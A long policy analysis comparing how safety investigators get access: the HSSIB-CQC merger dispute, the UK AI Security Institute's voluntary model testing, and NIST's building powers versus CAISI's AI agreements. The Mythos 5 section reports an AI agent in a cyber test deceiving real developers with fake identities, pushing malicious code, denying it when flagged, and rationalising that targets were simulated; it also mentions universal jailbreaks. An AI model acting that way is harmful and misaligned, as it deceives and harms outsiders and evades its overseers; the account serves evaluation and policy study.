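In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor who chairs NHS England, published the *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape*. It covered six organisations, including HSSIB and CQC, and recommended that HSSIB's functions move into CQC. The recommendation was surprising because Dash had reviewed CQC the year before, and the Health Secretary said that work had shown how the regulator "had been letting people down" (UK Parliament, *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England*, 2025).

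Dash wanted to reduce duplication. She found that investigations across the health service produced many recommendations but little tangible improvement. Clinical Services Journal's *Do we need to review our approach to patient safety* quotes her conclusion that the NHS had devoted considerable resources to safety but achieved "relatively small improvements".

A merger would probably not have helped much with this. Clinical Services Journal cites the review's figure of about 3,000 safety investigations a year. HSSIB published 16 reports with 20 recommendations in 2025–26, so moving it into CQC would hardly have reduced the total.

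The government accepted the recommendation and put it in a Health Bill. In its May 2026 fact sheet, *Health Bill*, the Department of Health and Social Care argued that a merger would make responsibilities clearer, that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, and that CQC could learn from HSSIB's methods.

The argument about attention has some merit, because HSSIB cannot make anyone follow its advice. But hospitals listen to CQC partly because it can punish them, and that power might also make their staff wary of talking to investigators who work for CQC. The same bill proposed giving CQC up to five years, instead of three, to prosecute providers for unsafe care.

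Opposition came from several parties. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP who has long supported HSSIB, called the plan a "dreadful mistake", as Titcombe reported in a patient safety newsletter. James, Llewelyn and colleagues report in *Streeting calls on Government to ‘face down’ powerful interests over NHS data* that Labour MPs also objected or asked for reassurance.

Ministers gave way after the bill reached the House of Lords. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that they had dropped the merger that week. The Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet the same day to say that the latest proposals preserved HSSIB's current legal status. The bill was still in the Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). HSSIB will keep its status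 under the 2022 Act whether Parliament passes the revised proposals or the bill fails.

### A barrier inside the regulator

The government had promised to keep the safe space inside CQC. CQC staff outside the investigation unit could have seen protected material only if one of the legal exceptions applied. The department also said it would delay the transfer until CQC had improved. In a Commons committee debate in July 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, the minister defended having one organisation with two separate functions.

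On paper, this barrier would have kept information from inspectors almost as well as the present law does, but it would have been harder to maintain in practice. The department wanted the two sides of CQC to "exchange skills", which would presumably have meant working together or moving staff between them. The 2022 Act bans the *disclosure* of protected material but has no general ban on using it. An investigator who became an inspector could remember which hospital had hidden its pump failures and choose to inspect it, without telling anyone why. HSSIB staff can already take jobs at CQC, but a merger would probably have made such moves more common. A ban on use would have helped, although it would be hard to enforce.

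Another difficulty, which an MP raised in the debate in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, was that CQC's legal duty to act on information might undermine the protection. If the investigation unit knew of a danger, CQC as an organisation might have to act on something its inspectors were not allowed to know. Parliament could have exempted CQC from that duty, but CQC would then have risked criticism for ignoring a danger its own staff had found.

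Staff would also have had to trust the barrier. Patient Safety Learning described a discussion of the merger among 130 people from a network of patient safety managers, about a third of whom had not been fully aware of the plan. If some specialists were not fully aware of it, a nurse could hardly have been expected to know which part of CQC might use her words against her. Several members of the network thought that the roles of investigator and regulator conflicted. CQC had made some of the same points to a parliamentary committee.

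CQC already has some experience of hosting investigators. HSIB's maternity investigation programme moved there in October 2023, when HSSIB took over the national investigations. But the programme does not have the safe space, so it cannot show whether staff would trust a barrier around protected material.

An information barrier would not have helped in cases where CQC itself was at fault. An MP asked how the merged body would handle such a case, and HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said it would be "very difficult" (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). She pointed out that an independent HSSIB can investigate any part of the system, including national bodies.

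An amendment proposed in the committee debate was meant to make the investigators more independent by having a committee of seven to thirteen people oversee the investigations. The Health Secretary would have chosen the chair, and a majority of members would have come from outside CQC. This might have protected an investigator who wanted to criticise CQC's inspections, but it would also have recreated much of a separate body inside the regulator. Little would have remained of the simplification that was the reason for the merger.

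## The UK AI Security Institute: access by agreement

AISI has no statutory right of access like the one that lets HSSIB's investigators enter a hospital. Its scientists test frontier models by agreement with the developers, who can withdraw that agreement without breaking the law. Ministers have presented this arrangement as a strength. In September 2026, however, Anthropic released a powerful model without letting AISI test it first, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models.

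### A research body inside the Cabinet Office

The British government founded the institute in 2023 and gave it its present name in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works jointly with the Home Office.

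AISI belonged to that department until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector, according to the government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The office that promotes AI now also employs the scientists who look for its dangers. This conflict is milder than the one that led Congress to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, because the Cabinet Office does not approve models and has no past approvals to defend. But ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain still have a reason to prefer favourable findings.

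AISI also has no legal right to report directly to Parliament, whereas the NTSB has that right with Congress. In a September letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his Commons committee had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. In November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The public could read this assessment because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, which another prime minister might not have done.

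The institute has more than 100 technical specialists. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American government's testing centre, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That puts AISI's budget at around $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Money and staff matter more to AISI than to most evaluation bodies, because its expertise is the main thing it can offer developers in return for access. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had reason to worry about the July changes. He warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

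AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to change a model or delay a release. It has no right of access, and developers face no penalty for refusing access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed with an MP that Britain could not stop models from being released. He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, so the country had to prepare for the risks as well as test for them.

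### What is known of the agreements

AISI's reach was smaller at first. By November 2024 it had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). But it wanted to work with more companies, and the government had promised legislation to make this easier. Earlier that year a Commons committee, worried about refusals, had asked the next government to name the developers responsible. Parliament has still not passed the promised law.

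The fullest public account of the agreements since then comes from the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken in July. Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test these companies' closed models before release, and that it had this access "as a result of capability, not statute".

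He did not mention xAI or Meta. In January a parliamentary question had asked whether xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The government has been more open about access that AISI obtained. Its spokespeople said in September that AISI was testing or had tested GPT-6 Astra, and Narayan said the same of Gemini 4 Argon in October. Ministers are therefore more likely to tell the public about access than about a refusal, which the public is more likely to learn about from a newspaper.

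The time allowed for testing seems to vary a good deal. Charlie Maynard, a committee member, raised two recent cases. AISI had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed, and it had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both men may have been right, since AISI can run many useful tests without knowing whether the released version behaves like the one it tested. Narayan later told the committee that AISI gets a first look at models "well before deployment", but did not say how long before.

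AISI's access can be fairly deep. Developers have let it test models with their classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests as a user makes them) switched off. It has also published extracts from models' written reasoning, and some authors count access to that reasoning as more than black-box access. Ministers' statements about these tests do not show that AISI receives the models' weights.

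Narayan's only statement about publication was that the institute aims to publish results where sensitivities allow. He did not say who decides what is too sensitive. The public statements omit other terms a lawyer would want in a contract: a minimum testing period, a duty to supply the final version of a model, and the notice a company must give before ending the arrangement.

There is no statutory firewall either. Narayan told the committee that AISI shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure. In the earlier inequality, *q* may therefore be fairly high. Britain has no regulator that can fine developers for releasing a dangerous frontier model, so *F* is low, which is probably why they tolerate the sharing. If Parliament created such a regulator, as MPs proposed in November 2026, developers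 might become more guarded with AISI unless the law also limited how the regulator could use the institute's information.

### Mythos 5, from delivery to report

Mythos 5 is one of the better documented cases. Anthropic restricted the model to approved users because of its cyber abilities. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had the model before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The short testing window at that stage left AISI with interim results.

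AISI kept testing after the release. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 evaluation attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are closed copies of a company's network. The models had to break in and find hidden targets. AISI allowed internet access and had the developers' classifiers switched off because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The Indian Express quoted Narayan as saying that the versions tested were not available to the general public.

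According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise. It set up fake GitHub accounts, submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, used a second false identity to vouch for the code, and emailed the developers to press them to approve it. When another user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new version and claimed to have corrected a mistake.

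The developer refused the code. AISI's security monitoring detected a test machine connecting through Tor, an anonymising network, and the institute shut down the running evaluations within about an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm.

AISI published its account in early August, about a week after the tests. On 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a longer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which rebuilt the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

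This is the strongest evidence that voluntary access can produce serious work. AISI tested a restricted model with its filters off and published findings that embarrassed the company that supplied it. A tester with only the public version could not have measured the same thing. But the results are less informative about ordinary use. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) noted that the test conditions differed substantially from commercial deployments.

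The case also supports developers who worry about giving outsiders deep access, because AISI's own exercise reached two strangers. The institute has responded by adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents that summer in their own or their contractors' tests, so AISI was not the only organisation to underestimate the models.

### September and October 2026

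Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI did not get the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

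De Zoete confirmed part of this in a letter to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and was in daily conversation with Anthropic. His letter shows that AISI was not singled out, but he did not explain why Anthropic withheld access outside the United States. ITPro asked the company and received no reply before publication. Bloomberg reported, in a story NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that AISI had received no explanation either.

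The American government had already imposed temporary export restrictions in June that kept foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The September decision may have been a consequence, but nobody has confirmed that on the record.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the skipped tests by arguing that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article countered that Anthropic might have made a one-off decision rather than adopted a policy, and that its next launch would show which.

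The next launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* relayed a report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

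Politico based that report on two anonymous sources, including the senior official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Bloomberg separately reported much the same instruction. Neither developer confirmed it to ITPro, and AISI's spokesperson said the institute was working closely with both companies and the US government but didn't say whether it had the models. The official's claim that the policy covered every new model is also a little puzzling, because AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both could be true if Washington wanted access before Britain but did not want to exclude it altogether. Even so, access would be of little use to AISI if it came after a model's launch.

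On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said AISI was now testing the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

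Newspapers treated this as the end of a ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had resumed, and Bloomberg called it a reversal of American policy. Narayan was more careful. He spoke of retaining access, which implies that it had not been lost, and The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model he named was Google's, whereas the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He spoke of the latest generation in the plural, which suggests that their models were included, but he did not confirm this or say whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

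When reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but did not claim to know whether it could test the next one.

### What agreement could not secure

Britain has learned a good deal from the voluntary system. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that every system AISI had tested had safeguards that could be bypassed. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Only a body that had tested many companies'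 models over time could have made that comparison. Narayan is probably also right that AISI's skill won it access, since a developer gains much more from testers who know how to break its filters than from an official with a checklist.

The system has been worse at guaranteeing AISI enough time to test. A developer that has finished a model loses money each week it delays release, so it has a reason to keep the testing window short. AISI can complain, but it would learn even less if it refused to test. The window for Mythos 5 was compressed even though the company was cooperating.

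A voluntary arrangement also doesn't guarantee continued access, because the company can stop without giving a reason, which invites suspicions that are hard to settle. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour. Nothing suggests that the report led to the decision, and the exclusion of every organisation outside the United States points to a different cause. Still, an institute that has to ask a company for its next model can never rule out that a harsh report might lose it access. The October study suggests that AISI did not hold back.

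Finally, nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree, though ministers can speak to the chief executive. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported that Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked companies to be responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its latest model, to strengthen its safety. The delay may have been the right decision, but Anthropic made it, and Burnham could not have used AISI to stop the company if Amodei had decided to go ahead.

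### Would a statute have helped?

Narayan argues against a statute on the grounds that the voluntary system already achieves what a law would be for, so anyone who wants to replace it should show that the replacement would do better. He has not ruled legislation out. The weakness in his argument is the assumption that a law would replace the current system. AISI could have a legal right of access and still keep its scientists and talk to developers. A smaller risk is that companies which now share more than any law would demand might retreat to the legal minimum.

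In September, by contrast, the obstacle was apparently another government. Whether a British law would have helped depends partly on whether Washington was asking or ordering. If the White House made a request, a British duty to provide the model would have given the company a good reason to decline politely. If it issued a binding order, as it did with the export restrictions in June, the company would have faced two conflicting laws. An American company would almost certainly obey the American law and, at most, respond to the British one by keeping the model out of Britain.

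Where the company was selling the model also matters. A British law would most naturally require testing before a developer releases a model in Britain. Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, so withholding the model from AISI would not have broken such a law. Parliament has little power over a product that nobody offers to British customers. Britain would still have had good reason to examine the model, since someone could steal or misuse it to attack a British hospital.

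A statute would have given Britain more leverage over models meant for general sale. If Britain had required a test of Opus 5.5 before its launch there, Anthropic would have had to persuade Washington to give AISI access or make British customers wait. That might have worked, because Anthropic would then have lobbied on AISI's behalf. But the American government might also have treated the law as a trade barrier, and British businesses would have gone without the model while the two governments argued. Narayan acknowledged to MPs in July that the developers' absence from Britain limited what policy could achieve. He somewhat overstated their absence, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company and its two main rivals are American.

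The case for a statute is therefore stronger for the problems unrelated to Washington. A law could set a minimum testing period and require the developer to supply the version it intends to release and respond to AISI's findings in writing. It could have given AISI more time with Mythos 5 in June, when the company was willing to cooperate and the model's release was already approaching. The changes ministers are considering to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly concern the reporting and review of AI incidents, from which the government would learn more about failures after they happen.

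## The US standards agency NIST: legal powers for buildings, agreements for AI

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It can do this before a model is released, when a finding could still prevent harm. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. NIST's building investigators have legal powers that its AI testers lack. They can enter a site, inspect records and issue subpoenas, but only after a building has failed.

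### Powers that begin with a collapse

Since 1985, NIST has had authority to investigate structural failures in buildings that the public uses, after consulting local authorities. The law that granted this authority, now 15 U.S.C. § 281a, kept NIST's reports out of damages suits but gave the agency no right to enter a site or demand a document. The engineers who first studied the 2001 collapse of the World Trade Center could neither compel anyone to hand over the towers' plans nor stop scrapyards from recycling the steel. Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act in October 2002.

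Under the Act, NIST's director chooses a team for each investigation, which must include at least one NIST employee and some outside experts, perhaps from universities, engineering firms or local government. The U.S. Code does not require the director to include the building's owner or builder, whereas the NTSB relies heavily on engineers from the companies involved. Leaving them out avoids much of the conflict of interest that RAND found in air accident investigations. The team loses some inside knowledge, but the loss may be small for an old building whose designers have retired or gone out of business.

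Team members who show credentials and a written notice may enter the site, or any other property that holds parts of the building, and may test and remove those parts. During reasonable hours they may inspect any related record, including design and maintenance records. NIST's director can issue subpoenas for witnesses and evidence anywhere in the United States, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce them. The Act's provisions on entry and subpoenas set no daily fine, so a team has a right of access and the help of a court, but no penalty for refusal.

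Other investigators and lawyers often want the same wreckage. The U.S. Code gives a NIST team's investigation priority over those of other federal agencies and, since 2022, over civil lawsuits. National Transportation Safety Board investigations take priority over NIST's. If the Attorney General decides that a crime may have caused the collapse, the law enforcement agency takes priority, but NIST's team may continue its work.

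The Act protects witnesses less than it protects evidence. After NIST publishes its report, the public can generally obtain the records the team received, subject to the usual freedom-of-information exemptions. The U.S. Code bans disclosure of volunteered safety information, but the ban is about as narrow as the one in the NTSB's law and does not cover anything directly related to the collapse. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* extends this ban to everyone who takes part in the investigation.

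Suppose an engineer tells the team that she made the columns too weak in the building that fell, and that she may have made the same mistake in another building. The ban does not cover her first admission, because it relates directly to the collapse. It may cover the second. Even then, as under the NTSB's law, an enforcement agency that received the information might act on it.

The inadmissibility rule in section 281a gives her more protection from lawsuits but, like the NTSB's rule, it applies only to damages suits and covers the report rather than the evidence behind it. Since 2022, teams have also had to cooperate with people who are suing, where this is practicable and does not compromise the investigation.

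A team must publish its report within 90 days of completing an investigation. NIST must hold regular public briefings during the investigation, and each year it must tell two congressional committees what its teams recommended and how far others have adopted the recommendations. The U.S. Code also requires a separate advisory committee to report to Congress on the teams' work.

NIST can only encourage others to follow its advice. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction* (2021) provision, the Act gives NIST no authority to require the adoption of building standards, codes or practices. State and local governments adopt most American building codes, and the Act does not oblige them to answer NIST's recommendations, unlike the Secretary of Transportation, who must answer the NTSB's.

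### Champlain Towers South

In the early hours of 24 June 2021, part of the 12-storey Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed, killing 98 people. The building had stood for 40 years, and there was no obvious reason for it to fall when it did. NIST began investigating within days. The team considered about two dozen explanations, interviewed survivors and tested materials from the site. NIST told Congress that the team also ran tests on full-scale replicas of parts of the building.

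NIST (2026) released the team's technical findings five years later, on 22 June. The pool deck's concrete slab rested on columns in the garage below. In early June 2021 the connections between the slab and two of these columns failed, a failure engineers call punching shear. The load shifted to neighbouring connections that were too weak to carry it, and cracks grew over the next three weeks. On 24 June the failure spread until the slab slipped off a supporting wall on its southern side. The slab sagged, broke away from the tower on its northern side and damaged two connections that supported the tower. The middle of the tower collapsed, followed by its eastern part.

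The team mainly blamed the original design, which fell far short of the building codes of the time, and the builders, who deviated from the drawings. The codes also had some limitations. Corrosion and later additions to the pool deck, such as heavy planters and paving, reduced the safety margin further. The team ruled out several other explanations, including sinkholes, storm surge and vibrations from nearby construction.

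Photographs from the weeks before the collapse showed cracks in a planter wall on the pool deck, and a nearby gate had dropped slightly and jammed, according to Associated Press' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026). Greg Batista, an engineer who looked at a leaking planter there in 2017, said in FOX 13 News' *Surfside condo collapse* that he had immediately recognised a structural problem. NIST's team could not have entered to check these signs, because its right of entry applies only to a failure under investigation, and nobody knew that a failure had already begun beneath the pool. Local officials were responsible for inspecting occupied buildings.

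The investigation was slow despite NIST's legal powers. Glenn Bell, one of its leaders, said that complicated tests, staffing, and problems with interviews and access to public records had added six or seven months, according to ENR's *NIST report on Champlain Towers collapse delayed to 2026*. A subpoena can compel witnesses to testify, but they may not remember details of construction work from 1980. The companies that designed and built the tower no longer exist, so the team could not ask them for their files.

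NIST transferred the physical evidence to the Miami-Dade police after it finished testing, according to ENR's *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police*. This probably did little to discourage witnesses from speaking openly, because nobody had provided the slabs and columns in confidence. Handing over interview notes would be riskier, since future witnesses might then expect their words to reach the police.

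The case also provides little evidence about whether the inadmissibility rule makes witnesses more honest. In 2022, four years before NIST explained the collapse, a judge approved a $1.02 billion settlement for the victims, so the families did not need NIST's conclusions to get compensation.

Florida's legislature also acted without waiting for NIST. In 2022 it required associations of apartment owners to save for major repairs. The state now also requires inspections of apartment buildings of three or more storeys once they are 30 years old, and every ten years after that, according to FOX 13 News. These rules mainly deal with upkeep, whereas NIST traced the narrow safety margins to design and construction. An inspector who looked only for decay could pass a well-maintained building with the same original flaw, so NIST's findings may still change what inspectors look for.

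The Associated Press called the June document a final report, but NIST said the team still had to write one, including its recommendations. The Act gives a team 90 days to report after completing an investigation, but sets no deadline for the investigation itself. NIST could therefore take more than five years without breaking the law. That pace would be much too slow for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

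### Agreements with five developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before and after release.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the models or say how many tests took place before release, so the total does not show how often CAISI had a result in time to influence a launch.

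Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the government may take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified facilities. There, government scientists can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, which few private evaluators could do.

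Because participation is wide, a developer's information may reach people well outside CAISI. The agreements are meant to lead to voluntary product improvements and to help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. A developer might be willing to let an engineer learn about a weakness in its safeguards but less willing to let that information reach an official who decides what it may sell abroad.

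Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI, which may make it awkward for the centre to criticise developers. Because CAISI depends on their goodwill and also helps the government follow the race with China, it may find it easier to publish faults in a Chinese model than in an American one.

In late 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK's AISI issued joint reports on pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them and did not risk losing future access by criticizing them.

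NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements sets out no terms on confidentiality or publication. It does not specify whether a developer such as OpenAI or xAI may review a report beforehand, object to its release, or block it if it is unfavourable. It also omits how long CAISI has for its tests and what happens if a company ends the arrangement. By contrast, a statute sets out what NIST must publish after a building collapse, and when.

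There is good reason to keep some details of AI tests secret, since a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help someone else do it. But keeping those details secret does not require open-ended discretion over the whole report. The building law deals with a similar problem by requiring a public report but forbidding NIST to release information if its director finds that releasing it might jeopardise public safety.

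### What a cooperative research agreement protects

One type of contract CAISI uses, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), gives companies statutory protection for their secrets. Under a CRADA, a government laboratory and an outside organisation share staff, equipment or information for joint research. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces such an agreement with a non-profit that develops software for secure computing. When NIST announced the May agreements with developers, it did not say whether they were CRADAs.

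Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code governs these agreements. It bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner. If a developer gave CAISI the design of its safety filter under a CRADA, a rival could not get the design through a freedom-of-information request.

The section also lets the agency withhold information produced by the joint research from the public for up to five years, if that information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. If CAISI discovered a weakness in the developer's filter, it might be able to withhold the discovery, depending on the details. Five years is reasonable for a new industrial process, but an AI model could easily be retired sooner, so users might never learn about the weakness while they were still relying on the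 model.

These rules protect a company mainly from competitors and the public. A lawyer could argue that the ban on disclosure also prevents a laboratory from passing secrets to another agency. But section 3710a does not expressly stop a government department from restricting the company's business based on what the department's own laboratory has learned, so it is not a limited-use rule like the one for reports to NASA or CISA.

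The OpenMined project might eventually give developers stronger technical protection. CAISI and OpenMined are studying ways to test AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential. A developer could then let CAISI run an evaluation without giving it every secret involved. The method would not hide the test result, however, and a bad result may be what the developer fears most.

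### The export-control order of June 2026

The Commerce Department also runs export controls, through a different bureau. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The company suspended the models for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying. It had released Fable 5 three days earlier.

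RUSI, a British security research institute, reports two reasons for the order: concern about emerging technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak that an adversary might exploit. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

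The public record does not show whether CAISI's findings played any part in the order. A CAISI test is not among the reasons RUSI reports. But a jailbreak is the kind of flaw CAISI looks for, and Lutnick had authority over both CAISI and the export controls, so a developer cannot easily rule out a connection.

This uncertainty matters for candour even if CAISI had nothing to do with the order. The United States has no regulator for frontier models, so a developer might previously have assumed that *F*, the penalty if an enforcer acted on its information, was close to zero. The June order showed that *F* could mean losing all sales of two major products for an unknown period. The developer also has no good way to estimate *q*, the chance that something it tells CAISI will lead to such an order.

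The order differed from ordinary safety enforcement because there was no published standard Anthropic could have checked its models against. That makes the risk harder for a company to manage. A mine operator can read the safety code and correct a violation before the inspector comes, but a developer would have to guess which jailbreak the Commerce Secretary might consider too serious.

The Census Bureau is also part of the Commerce Department, but Title 13 bars even the Secretary from using companies' answers to its surveys for anything except statistics. CAISI has no comparable published rule against sharing a developer's test results with the officials who run export controls.

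But the threat of an order may have helped CAISI obtain models. About ten days before Lutnick's letter, the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government preview models that met a classified threshold before any other partner did. RUSI observes that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily, and that companies may benefit commercially from a reputation as a trusted partner. Although Anthropic had been the target of the June order, American testing organisations reportedly still got Mythos 5.1 before its September release.

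This kind of pressure is better at getting developers to provide a model for testing than at getting them to be candid about it. A developer that fears another suspension has a strong reason to let CAISI run its tests, but an equally strong reason not to mention a jailbreak that its own staff found and CAISI missed.

The June dispute was partly about how serious a particular flaw was, which an evaluation body could help judge. RUSI reports that the White House and Anthropic were later said to be working on a framework for judging the severity of flaws in AI models. CAISI would be an obvious choice to apply such a framework. Its judgments would be more convincing if it published its method and if the official who signs export orders could not tell it what to conclude.

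### Closer to the White House

The centre's independence came under further scrutiny in November 2026, just after it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The news agency cited two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked to remain anonymous. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

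The centre was also short of leadership and money. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was its acting director. The centre's budget was only $10 million a year, and it depended heavily on staff who could earn far more at the companies they tested. The Associated Press reported that some had already left.

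The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has not publicly given a reason. The results may have become too sensitive, it may have had too few staff, or somebody may have told it to stop. Each of these would call for a different remedy, so the lack of an explanation is itself a problem.

Critics told the Associated Press that the government might politicise the centre's work, or alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He feared this would draw attention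 away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and said the government should explain such important decisions in public.

None of these critics identified a finding that the White House had changed. But when a centre stops publishing its reports, outsiders lose the easiest way to detect such changes. If CAISI published its tests of a model and the White House then called the model safe, independent researchers could check that claim against the tests. Without the reports, they have to rely on leaks from officials who already fear repercussions.

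There is a serious argument for bringing the centre closer to the White House, where it might gain prominence and perhaps more funding. NIST is organisationally distant from the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model, and the centre has no power to act on its own findings. A president who hears directly from its scientists may act faster than one who receives a summary from a department with many other concerns. The White House has also shown a strong interest in which governments see new models first, since it reportedly asked developers to withhold some from British testers until American authorities had examined them.

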